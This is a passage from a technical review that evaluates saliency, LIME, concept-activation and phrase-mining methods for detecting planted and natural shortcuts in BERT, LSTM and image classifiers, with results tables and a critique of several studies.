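| LSTM, averaged gradient | 0.28, 0.25, 0.59 | 0.23, 0.27, 0.48 | 0.28, 0.20, 0.60 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.76, 0.35, 0.68 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.95 | 0.83, 0.80, 0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.84, 0.66, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.66 |
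| Random order | 0.06, 0.00, 0.03 | 0.10, 0.01, 0.07 | 0.10, 0.01, 0.06 |

On BERT, the gradient norm is the best method. Its precision is 0.99 or more on seven of the nine datasets, and its lowest precision is 0.87, on IMDB, which has long reviews. Its mean rank was never worse than 2, the best possible value for two tokens. This is surprising, since it is the simplest method of the group and other researchers had dismissed it because its scores have no sign. Gradient times input does far worse, with precision between 0.29 and 0.59.

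The LSTM results are almost the reverse. Gradient times input always ranks the planted token first when there is only one. On the six two-token datasets, the gradient norm has a precision of only about 0.5, and gradient times input does better on five of them. The norm's mean ranks on these datasets run from 11 to 50, which suggests that it usually ranks one of the two tokens at the top and the other far lower. Its precision is also low for single tokens in toxicity comments, at 0.37, but the mean rank is 2, so it misses narrowly. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because BERT has residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, but they didn't test this.

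A method that passes the single-token test can still fail on two tokens. On the LSTM, gradient times input scores 1.00 for single tokens but 0.35 for a token in context in IMDB reviews. Its mean rank there was 212, worse than the 161 of a random order, so it must often have ranked a token the model relied on near the bottom. One possible reason is that the third special token is necessary for both labels, so a signed score has no obvious direction for it. LIME on BERT drops less, from 1.00 to 0.59 in toxicity comments. Testing only on single tokens would overstate how reliable these methods are, and many real shortcuts, including ratings, have several tokens.

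### How the settings change the results

How well a saliency method works depends partly on its settings, which users often leave at their defaults. For the gradient norm on BERT, though, the settings hardly matter. The L1 norm (the sum of the components' absolute values) gives the same precision as the L2 norm. Precision is also the same whether the gradient is taken of the predicted probability or of the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

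Integrated gradients are much more sensitive. The table below shows their precision on BERT for SST2, with 100 steps. The padding token fills out short texts to the length of the others in a batch.

| Baseline | Start from | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Raw score | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Hidden-word placeholder | Raw score | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
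| Hidden-word placeholder | Probability | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Padding token | Raw score | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

A user who tuned the baseline on single tokens would pick the padding token and then find only 14% of the tokens in ordered pairs. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference, apart from some gains for a token in context when starting from the probability.

With a zero baseline, integrated gradients had exactly the same precision on BERT as gradient times input on all nine datasets, so its extra steps evidently did not help. This is probably because BERT rescales every embedding to a standard size before using it, so shrinking the embeddings towards zero barely changes the output until they are nearly zero.

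LIME's precision improves with more altered copies of the text, but most of the gain comes by 1,000 copies. On BERT, precision for single tokens in toxicity comments rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. For ordered pairs in IMDB, it rose from 0.44 to 0.70 and then 0.71 at the same counts. Precision also depends on what replaces a removed word. For a token in context in SST2, it was 0.88 with the unknown-word token, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 with plain deletion. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning adjusts the unknown-word token but never uses the mask token. On the LSTM, however, deletion did better than the unknown-word token for a token in context in toxicity comments, with 0.96 compared with 0.85.

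### The dispute over averaging

Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the components of each token's gradient instead of taking the L2 norm, because an average can be negative and they took its sign to show whether the token pushes the prediction up or down. In the first version of their paper, gradients and integrated gradients found single-token shortcuts planted in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the averaging.

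Averaging the components of a token's gradient can hide an important token, because positive and negative components cancel. Suppose one token has the gradient (3, −3) and another has (0.1, 0.1). A small change to the first token's embedding can have a large effect on the output, and its gradient has an L2 norm of 4.2, but the average is 0. The second token's gradient has a norm of 0.14 and an average of 0.1, so ranking by the average puts the second token first. The sign of the average isn't very meaningful either. It gives the direction in which the output moves when every component of the embedding rises by the same amount, and that change does not correspond to having more or less of the word.

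Judging from the published figures, most of the failures probably come from scores with the wrong sign. For single tokens in SST2, the averaged gradient ranked the planted token first in 41% of texts, yet the token's mean rank was 12, about the same as for a random order. In the other 59%, it must have ranked around 20th on average, which is close to last in texts of this length. The method apparently gave the token an extreme score almost every time, but often a negative one. Ranking by absolute value would probably have found it much more often.

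Averaging doesn't fully account for the 12% to 13%, however. Bastings and colleagues also averaged gradients on the same kind of task and got 41% to 43%, so something else must have differed, perhaps the planted words or the amount of training data. Pezeshkpour and colleagues cite *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) for averaging, but it gives little reason to prefer averaging to L2 norms, since the two methods' scores are never more than 0.03 apart. Its tests had no planted answer, which may be why they did not reveal the difference.

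Pezeshkpour and colleagues later dropped the planted-word experiment from their paper but kept averaging gradients. The averaged gradients still found the ratings in most film reviews, so a method can be useful even with a poor setting. But because they averaged, their comparison of ordinary saliency with the combined method may understate what ordinary saliency can do.

### What planted tokens leave untested

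The planted tokens are easy targets because they are new to the vocabulary, so they have no other meaning to interfere with the shortcut, and because they always determine the label. Bastings and colleagues chose them partly because the correct ranking is clearer when a token is more important. "Spielberg" is a weaker clue, since 8% of the SST2 texts that mention him are negative. With such a name, the model's prediction also depends on the rest of the sentence, so nobody knows where the name should rank.

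Some of the same researchers followed up with *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2022). They planted a token-in-context shortcut in SST2, described each text by its five most salient tokens, using the gradient norm on BERT, and clustered the texts. One of three clusters contained all 227 planted texts and no others. When they instead described texts by pointwise mutual information, the word-count statistic from the first section, one cluster contained 226 of the 227, but they made up only 22% of it.

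They then applied the method to 2,500 real IMDB reviews that BERT had labelled negative, of which 245 contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Four of the five clusters had top terms like "terrible" and "worst", while the fifth had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Ratings appeared in 98% of the fifth cluster's reviews, but the cluster contained only half of the 245 reviews with ratings. Most of the other half had at most one digit among their five most salient tokens.

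The experiment can't distinguish between two possible explanations for the missing half. The gradient norm may have been low for ratings that the model used, or the model may have classified those reviews by their prose, in which case the low scores were correct. With planted tokens, accuracy near 100% rules out the second explanation, and losing that check is the main drawback of using natural words. Editing the rating in each missing review would help to decide.

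Computing precision at $k$ also requires knowing the planted tokens and how many there are. An investigator with a real model knows neither and sees only a list of words. "Zeroa" would stand out in any list, but "problem" or "recycled" would not. Clustering made the digits conspicuous by separating them from the words of complaint, though other researchers had already reported that IMDB classifiers use ratings. Even a perfect ranking, with both tokens of an ordered pair always on top, shows only that the tokens matter, not that their order decides the label.

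*DBR* (2025), a method for training models to depend less on shortcuts, treats the tokens with the highest integrated-gradients scores in a text as shortcuts, without a person checking them. This would be right for a text with a planted shortcut if the scores were faithful, but in ordinary reviews the top tokens are often genuine features, as the section on comparing datasets showed. *DBR* also reduces each token's integrated gradients to an L2 norm. Bastings and colleagues did not test that setting, so their figures don't indicate how well *DBR* finds even planted tokens.

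The experiments cover only English texts and tasks with two labels, and each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. Bastings and colleagues say that anyone interested in syntax or word overlap should repeat the protocol with that kind of shortcut. This need not take much compute, since all of their experiments took 35 hours on Google's specialised chips.

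### Larger language models

The figures in this section come from old, small models. The BERT model has 109 million parameters and the LSTM has 5.4 million, while current language models have billions. Nobody appears to have rerun the full protocol on a large language model in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have planted actor names in film reviews for large language models, but they did so to test a method that traces the shortcut through individual attention heads.

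*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) presents a Google tool that highlights the influential parts of a prompt for models such as Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. The tool offers the gradient norm and gradient times input, mainly because both are fast, and Tenney and colleagues cite Bastings and colleagues for the view that the gradient norm is a good default. But that recommendation was for BERT, and the LSTM results show that the gradient norm can fail badly on another architecture. Tenney and colleagues also caution that most saliency methods don't predict how a model will behave when the input changes.

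There are also technical reasons to expect different results from decoder-only models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that these models produce output one token at a time, so gradient scores have to cover many steps and can accumulate noise. This should be less of a problem for a classifier that answers with a single word.

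The studies most similar to the protocol also use tasks with a known answer. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave six models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, prompts containing 10 to 100 worked examples, only one of which revealed the rule. For instance, "aa" becoming "aaaa" fits both "add two letters" and "double the letters", but "vvv" becoming "vvvvv" fits only "add two letters". If a model then applies the right rule to a new case, it must have used the revealing example, and a faithful method should give that example one of the two highest scores.

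The gradient norm often did better than integrated gradients and attention, which agrees with the BERT results. But no method was reliable across tasks and models, and some often failed on a simple task that only required looking up a value given earlier in the prompt. Gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models. Erasing each example in turn worked best, which Ye and colleagues consider unsurprising because they designed the tasks to be unsolvable without the revealing example.

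Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), hid a made-up password in a long irrelevant text and asked a model, mainly LLaMA-2-7B, to repeat it. They measured what share of the total saliency fell on the password sentence, the question and the opening instructions. Even in short prompts, more than half of the saliency fell on the irrelevant text, and in prompts of 10,000 tokens more than 90% did. The methods they tested included the gradient norm.

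The gradient norm may be better than this result suggests, because the measure adds up scores instead of ranking them. Suppose 50 relevant tokens score 20 each and 4,000 irrelevant ones score 1 each. The irrelevant text then has 80% of the total, even though every relevant token ranks above every irrelevant one. Such a method would work well for finding spurious features in a top-*k* list. The heatmaps are more worrying for that purpose. In one made with a different method, AT2, punctuation marks and common words such as "the" and "of" received substantial scores and could easily be mistaken for candidate features.

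Other recent comparisons use no planted shortcut. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests methods on Llama-3.1-8B with IMDB reviews, among other data, by masking the tokens that each method ranks highest. This test needs no special training, but masked text is unlike the model's usual input, so a prediction may change because the text is damaged and not because the masked tokens were important. For a large classifier, it is safer to plant a shortcut of the expected kind in its own training data and see which method finds it.

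## Altered images: detecting a signal nobody has named

This section relies mostly on evidence from images because that evidence most directly tests whether an explanation can reveal a problem the user does not already suspect. Planted tokens cannot show this. Explanations have worked well when someone already suspected a problem. For instance, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In several studies, however, people struggled to find such faults themselves, and Adebayo and colleagues wanted to know why. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the radiographs.

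### Planting a tag, a stripe or a blur

Adebayo and colleagues used models that sort hand radiographs into five age groups, knee radiographs into five grades of arthritis, and dog photographs into ten breeds. They altered the training images of one class, such as the pre-puberty hands, by adding the tag "MGH" or vertical stripes, or by blurring the background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but a person could overlook the blur.

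They then measured whether each model relied on the signal. They took images without the signal that the model did not assign to the altered class $j$, added the signal, and counted how many the model now assigned to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(\text{prediction with signal} = j \,\bigm|\, \text{prediction without signal} \neq j\bigr)$$

The score comes from a counterfactual edit to the image's pixels. Suppose a model puts 160 clean hand radiographs in age groups other than pre-puberty. If adding a tag to each image moves 144 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 144/160, or 0.90. The study classed models that scored above 0.85 as *spurious*, and models that scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals as *normal*. It does not cover models in between, where many real models presumably fall.

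Four of the explanation methods give each pixel a saliency score, which users see as a heatmap. Gradients and integrated gradients work much as they do for text. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 copies of the image with random noise added, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network.

### Three measures

The researchers compared heatmaps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They used it in three measures:

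- *Known-signal detection* compares the spurious model's heatmap of an image that contains the signal with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- *Cause for concern* compares the spurious model's heatmap of a clean image with the normal model's heatmap of the same image. It stands for a user who doesn't know the signal and sees only images without it. A high value is bad, because the faulty model then looks like a sound one.
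- *False alarm* compares the two models' heatmaps of an image that contains the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model then looks faulty. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

The table gives the results for the tag. Each cell lists hands, knees and dogs, in that order.

| | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, against ideal heatmap |
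|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |

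The first column suggests that someone who suspects the tag and looks at tagged images will usually see it highlighted. For blur, the same measure was only 0.13 to 0.35, so the heatmaps mostly missed the blurred background even when the model relied on it. But another table in the paper's appendix seems to give values of 0.49 to 0.92 for blurred hand radiographs, so it is unclear how badly the methods failed.

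### Cause for concern without a baseline

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods do not reveal a tag the user doesn't know about. The results for guided backpropagation fit that conclusion, with cause-for-concern values of 0.64 to 0.75. The other three methods have values between 0.32 and 0.42, which is only weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb. Taken at face value, these lower values mean that the spurious model's heatmaps of clean images looked quite different from the normal model's, which is the good result. The same three methods have even lower values for blur, 0.22 to 0.38, which would mean that blur is easier to discover than the tag, even though people can hardly see it.

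But low values don't show that the methods work, either, because heatmaps from two normal models may also differ. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained the same kind of network twice on the same chest radiographs. The two networks' SmoothGrad heatmaps had an average SSIM of only 0.176 on one dataset and 0.270 on another, and the values for gradients and integrated gradients were below 0.5. Adebayo and colleagues used different images and networks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a value of 0.35 may be no lower than two normal models would get. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind but don't report how similar the normal models' heatmaps were to each other.

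Without that baseline, the cause-for-concern values are poor evidence in either direction. They also don't account for the engineer having only one model. She can't compare a faulty model with a sound one, so a difference between their heatmaps helps her only if the faulty model's heatmap looks wrong on its own.

Saliency maps can sometimes reveal a spurious signal that the user doesn't already suspect. In a test in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the training images of cars had a white square in the corner. The model was 98.0% accurate on images with the square and 63.0% accurate on clean ones. On clean images, its saliency map still peaked in that empty corner 56% of the time. Grad-CAM, a method that marks broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer, peaked there 92% of the time. A user who saw heatmaps repeatedly peak in an empty corner would have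 good reason to investigate, even without knowing about the square. However, Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, and a shortcut that always appears in the same place is probably the easiest kind to discover this way.

### False alarms

The last column of the table is more troubling than the cause-for-concern values. It shows how closely the *normal* model's heatmap of a tagged image resembles one that highlights only the tag. A normal model barely reacts to the tag, so this figure should be far below the one for known-signal detection. The largest gap is 0.21, for integrated gradients on hands. The gap is only 0.01 for SmoothGrad on knees, and for gradients on dogs the normal model scores higher than the spurious one, at 0.76 versus 0.71. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it.

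This also weakens the paper's more positive conclusion, that explanations can confirm a model's reliance on a visible signal the user already knows. Adebayo and colleagues advise users to explain images that contain the suspected signal, and to explain the score of the class associated with it. Users who follow this advice will often see the tag highlighted even when the model does not rely on it. Pasting the tag onto clean images and counting the changed predictions is more reliable, and the researchers used this test themselves to decide which models were faulty. A heatmap therefore adds little once someone has named a signal that is easy to add or remove.

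They also infer from the higher false-alarm values that the methods are more likely to raise a false alarm than to warn of a real fault. This doesn't follow, because a low cause-for-concern value is a good result for a method.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) also reports false alarms, in which heatmaps sometimes put disproportionate relevance on a black border around the image, even for a model that had never learned to use the border. In the textbook's test, by contrast, the normal model's heatmaps rarely peaked in the corner. One possible cause of false alarms is that a tag or border is conspicuous. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes a study of watermarks, argues that explanations depend on how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

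### Concepts someone has to choose

Concept activation works with whole concepts instead of pixels. The user collects images that show a concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag. The method then fits a linear classifier to a hidden layer's activations to separate these images from others. Finally, it measures how much a class's score rises as the hidden representation moves towards the concept.

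When Adebayo and colleagues supplied the tag or the stripe as a concept, the method detected the spurious models' reliance on it, but it did not detect blur. It seemed less prone to false alarms than heatmaps. When they supplied only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test found no difference between the spurious and normal models, so the results did not show that a concept was missing from the list.

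An automatic version cuts images into segments and uses those as concepts, so nobody has to name a concept in advance. But it isolated the tag as its own segment in only 25% of the examples tested, and it was ineffective for the stripe and the blur. Influence functions have a similar limitation. Tagged training images come up when the user picks a tagged test image, but a user who has never thought about tags has no reason to pick one.

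### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants had been told explicitly about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
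|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both the warning and concept activation rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2. With concept activation, someone has to choose the signal before it can appear in the explanation.

The paper's claim that no method was effective without a warning is a little too harsh. Unwarned participants rated the spurious model 3 with any of the three explanations and 4 without one, and the paper marks all three lower ratings as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and concept activation, they also rated the spurious model below the normal one. Still, 3 is the middle of the scale, and an engineer who gave that rating might well approve the model for use. One-point differences are also hard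 to interpret here, because warned participants who saw only the predictions rated the spurious model above the normal one, 4 to 3.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment with the same basic design. Participants' ratings of a model that relied on image backgrounds varied widely, and they did not reject it as clearly as they rejected models with other faults.

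People do not necessarily prefer the explanations that help them most. In the black-border study, 125 participants (25 per method) judged whether the border had affected a prediction. They were right most often with concept relevance propagation, the method the paper proposes, but rated two kinds of fine-grained heatmap as clearest. The border was a known artifact, so this study too tested whether people could check for a feature rather than discover one.

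### A classifier reads the explanations

Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that the cause-for-concern measure cannot tell a good explanation from a useless one. They built an ideal heatmap, which highlights exactly what each model uses, and another of random noise. The ideal heatmap scored 0.991 for cause for concern and the random one 0.996. On known-signal detection, the random heatmap scored 0.965, close to the perfect 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues had found that two random images have an SSIM of practically zero, so the result must depend heavily on how one scales or generates the maps. This is another reason to be cautious with every figure in their table, including the false alarms.

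Cardozo and colleagues propose a different test. A second classifier takes one explanation at a time and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The explainer's score is this classifier's accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5. The ideal heatmap scored 0.823 and the random one 0.512. The ideal heatmap doesn't reach 1 because both models should use the same features on clean images from unaltered classes.

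For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models from different random starting points. They trained the second classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on unseen images and models. The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes. The signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. The table gives accuracy on all images, with accuracy on clean images from unaltered classes in brackets.

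| | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, dSprites | 0.80 (0.59) | 0.83 (0.69) | 0.72 (0.61) |
| Integrated gradients, 3dshapes | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.99 (0.98) |
| Influential examples, dSprites | 0.89 (0.86) | 0.88 (0.83) | 0.80 (0.71) |
| Influential examples, 3dshapes | 0.68 (0.62) | 0.87 (0.84) | 0.70 (0.65) |
| Extracted concepts, dSprites | 0.72 (0.58) | 0.71 (0.60) | 0.74 (0.65) |
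| Extracted concepts, 3dshapes | 0.60 (0.56) | 0.72 (0.64) | 0.57 (0.57) |

Every figure is above 0.5. The bracketed ones are the most surprising, because those images contain no signal and don't belong to the class associated with it. On 3dshapes, the second classifier could nearly always identify a spurious model from a heatmap of such an image, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that a person could use.

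The title of their paper says that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown correlations, but the signal was unknown only in a narrow sense. The second classifier had learned from explanations of 70 models with the same signal, which someone had to plant on purpose. An engineer with one suspect model has nothing to train such a classifier on. The researchers also did not test whether a classifier trained on squares would recognise a model that relies on a stripe, which would have been much closer to the engineer's problem.

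The two papers are therefore compatible. Explanations can contain traces of a spurious feature that people cannot see, and Cardozo and colleagues call for methods that extract them. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) make some progress towards this in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* by auditing heatmaps with statistics instead of by eye. They point out that models can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans even where people see no sign of it. Their method locates the regions involved without anyone having to recognise them, but the user still has to name the attribute, such as sex.

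### From images to text

Highlights on text also require an input that contains the spurious feature. If a review doesn't mention Spielberg, highlights on that review cannot point to his name. The clue of the empty corner has no equivalent in text, because a name has no fixed place in a review.

Text has an advantage, however, when an investigator pools scores over a dataset. The ranked list includes words from every text, so nobody has to guess which text to open, and a word is easier to recognise than a faint patch on a heatmap. The workers who cleaned the newsgroup classifier picked out header words such as "Host" and "Posting" without being told about them. These words were easy to spot, but their discovery means that the pessimistic result for images should not be assumed to apply fully to word lists. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*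 (2025) pools image saliency in a similar way, by summarising it for each meaningful region, and found shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images.

Pooling also helps people with text in other ways. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to edit hotel reviews so that a fake-review detector became less confident. Explanations of a BERT model's individual predictions did not help the workers, but overall word weights did. However, these weights came from a simpler linear model trained to imitate BERT.

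Blur is the closest match to an abstract feature such as word overlap. Heatmaps have trouble with blur, much as word lists miss word overlap, because neither has a natural way to display the feature.

It is still unknown whether false alarms are as common in text, and the SSIM values can't be used to find out. The planted-token protocol includes a second model that never learned the shortcut, so researchers could check how often a saliency method ranks the special token first for that model. The published precision figures cover only models that had learned the shortcut. Until someone runs this check, there is as much reason to doubt a high-ranking word in a text classifier as a highlighted tag.

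No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people can find unknown spurious features in a text classifier. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) examined how to design explanations, not how well people detect faults with them. Participants who saw explanations from a fake-review classifier complained that highlighted words explained little unless they were also told why the words mattered.

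The closest recent work is *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. Theirs had 6,144 features for a BERT classifier of news articles, with only eight active on any one token. Their tool ranks the features by how often they accompany a given prediction or error. Five PhD students each explored the classifier for 30 minutes and were asked, among other things, whether any features were surprising. The students found the rankings helpful, but some features had no clear meaning, and the short snippets on screen often left out the context needed to judge a feature. The researchers had not planted a shortcut, so they could not measure how often participants would detect one.

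*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied causes that nobody knew in advance, but its users were AI agents and the models under study were chatbots. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. For many such cases, an agent read the conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. Three tools for reading the model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve the predictions, although the same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into the model. The agents also had an easier job than finding a cause themselves, since each question named the edit to check.

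## Word patterns and attention heads: finding shortcuts of several words

Some shortcuts are phrases whose individual words look harmless. A model may treat "because he's" as a sign of a negative review, but a ranked list of single words would show "because" and "he's" separately, among hundreds of other common words. Such a list also leaves out word order, which determines the label in the ordered-pair shortcut that Bastings and colleagues planted. Researchers have tried to recover whole patterns by shortening texts and by mining frequent phrases. They have also looked inside the model for the components that turn a name into a label.

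### Cutting a text down until the label changes

*Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023) looks for patterns in one text at a time. It uses integrated gradients to choose an unimportant token, hides it, runs the model again, and repeats this until the predicted label changes. It then restores the last token it hid. The words now visible, together with the predicted label, form a candidate pattern.

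In an invented inference pair, the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is holding an instrument". A model might keep predicting contradiction as the other words are removed, and change its prediction only when "Nobody" is removed too. The pattern would then be "Nobody", with the label contradiction. If the model also needed "guitar", the pattern would include both words, so a pattern can have gaps and span two sentences.

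A pattern found in one text may be a fluke, so the method scores how generally each pattern holds and checks it on a second dataset. Nobody has to mark suspicious words or describe shortcuts in advance. For natural language inference, the researchers used a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI and took ANLI, whose writers tried to fool existing models, as the second dataset. For sentiment, they used a model trained on tweets and took Amazon reviews as the second dataset. The datasets in each pair differ more from each other than the two kinds of Amazon product review that Wang and colleagues compared, so they are less likely to share a bias.

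None of these datasets contained planted shortcuts, so the patterns the method flags occur naturally in the data. But the researchers did not validate these patterns separately, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

The cutting step can also produce meaningless patterns. According to the published pseudocode, the loop ends once it has hidden every token, and the method keeps the version before that. If the model labels a blank text neutral, a neutral text may keep its label until every token is hidden, and whichever token is hidden last becomes a "trigger" for neutral. Testing the pattern on other texts may not expose the mistake if the model often predicts neutral.

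### Phrases that keep their label in new surroundings

Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, start from the whole training set instead:

1. Find every word sequence that occurs in enough training texts, at least 20 for one collection of film reviews (Movies) and 100 for SST-2.
2. Run the model on the training texts and keep the sequences that are strongly associated with one of its predictions.
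3. Put each remaining sequence into other surroundings, and keep it if the model still mostly predicts the same label.

For step 2 they use a normalised version of the PMI from the first section:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(s; y) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(y \mid s)}{P(y)}}{-\log P(s,y)}$$

Here $s$ is the sequence and $y$ is the predicted label. The score ranges from −1 (never together) through 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). It favours common phrases. For example, if half of all predictions are positive and a phrase occurs in 4% of texts, it scores only 0.22 even when the model labels all of those texts positive.

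An accurate model's predictions mostly match the true labels, so a phrase that is common in negative reviews can pass step 2 even if the model ignores it. Step 3 is meant to catch such phrases. The new surroundings come from other training texts and must be neutral, meaning the model gives each label a probability of about one half. In Zhang and colleagues' toy example, every book review in the training data is positive and every film review is negative. They would place "this book" before "is on the table" or "was played in the cinema" and check whether the prediction is still positive.

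For film reviews, a phrase passed if the average prediction over the new texts was above 0.7. Since the surroundings alone score about 0.5, the phrase must have changed the prediction, so this tests whether the model relies on it. The test is easy to pass, though, because even a small effect can move a prediction from 0.5 to above 0.7. If effects add up as they do in a logistic regression, an effect that raises a neutral text from 0.5 to 0.7 would, in the opposite direction, lower a review's probability of being positive only from 0.95 to 0.89.

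The new texts are also clumsy. One reads "the cinematography and general beauty of this part 't seem to breathtaking", and the broken grammar may affect the prediction as much as the phrase does.

The table shows how many sequences remained after each step. In MultiRC, the model predicts whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct. In CLIMATE-FEVER, it predicts whether a document is relevant to a claim about the climate.

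| | Frequent sequences | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 350 | 228 | 154 |
| SST-2 | 125 | 67 | 17 |
| MultiRC | 547 | 130 | 127 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 272 | 79 | 77 |

Step 3 removed three quarters of the remaining candidates on SST-2 but almost none on MultiRC and CLIMATE-FEVER. Perhaps nearly every associated phrase in those two datasets affects the model's predictions, or perhaps the test is too lenient.

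A comparison with LIME doesn't show whether step 3 helps. Zhang and colleagues measured how highly LIME ranked the words of each rule in the texts where the rule applied, with 1 as the best score. The 15 rules with the widest coverage scored 0.91 on Movies, 0.84 on SST-2 and 0.90 on MultiRC. Without step 3, the scores were 0.92, 0.84 and 0.89.

### Planted phrases

To find out how many shortcuts the method misses, Zhang and colleagues put fixed phrases at the start of training texts. For example, they paired "The following comment is" with negative film reviews and "ten nine eight seven" with the answer "false" in MultiRC. They varied how many training texts contained a phrase (20% or 80%) and how often the phrase came with its usual label (60% or 90%). The table gives the percentage of planted phrases that the method found.

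| | 90% match, in 80% of texts | 90% match, in 20% of texts | 60% match, in 80% of texts | 60% match, in 20% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 100 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| SST-2 | 62 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| MultiRC | 100 | 88 | 12 | 12 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 100 | 62 | 38 | 38 |

The method reached the 100% on MultiRC highlighted in the paper's abstract only when four fifths of the training texts contained planted phrases. Natural shortcuts are usually much rarer. Even "Posting", the header word in the newsgroup data, appeared in only 22% of the posts. The 20% columns are therefore more informative, and they show that the method never found all the planted phrases at that rate.

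The method fails most clearly on SST-2, where it missed phrases that Zhang and colleagues had added to most of the texts. They note that few sequences are frequent in such short texts, but this can't explain the misses, because the added phrases were frequent.

The low figures for a 60% match are harder to judge. A phrase that points to the wrong label 40% of the time is a poor clue, and a model that had learned to classify from the rest of the review might well ignore it, in which case the method should not report it. Bastings and colleagues ruled out this doubt by testing their models on texts that all contained the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues kept the planted phrases out of their test sets and relied on other explanation methods to confirm that the models had learned them.

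They also describe the damage inconsistently. The abstract mentions an 18.8% drop in performance, but the results section describes the effect on test performance as minimal. One would expect a minimal effect when the test texts don't contain the phrases.

### Phrases found in unaltered data

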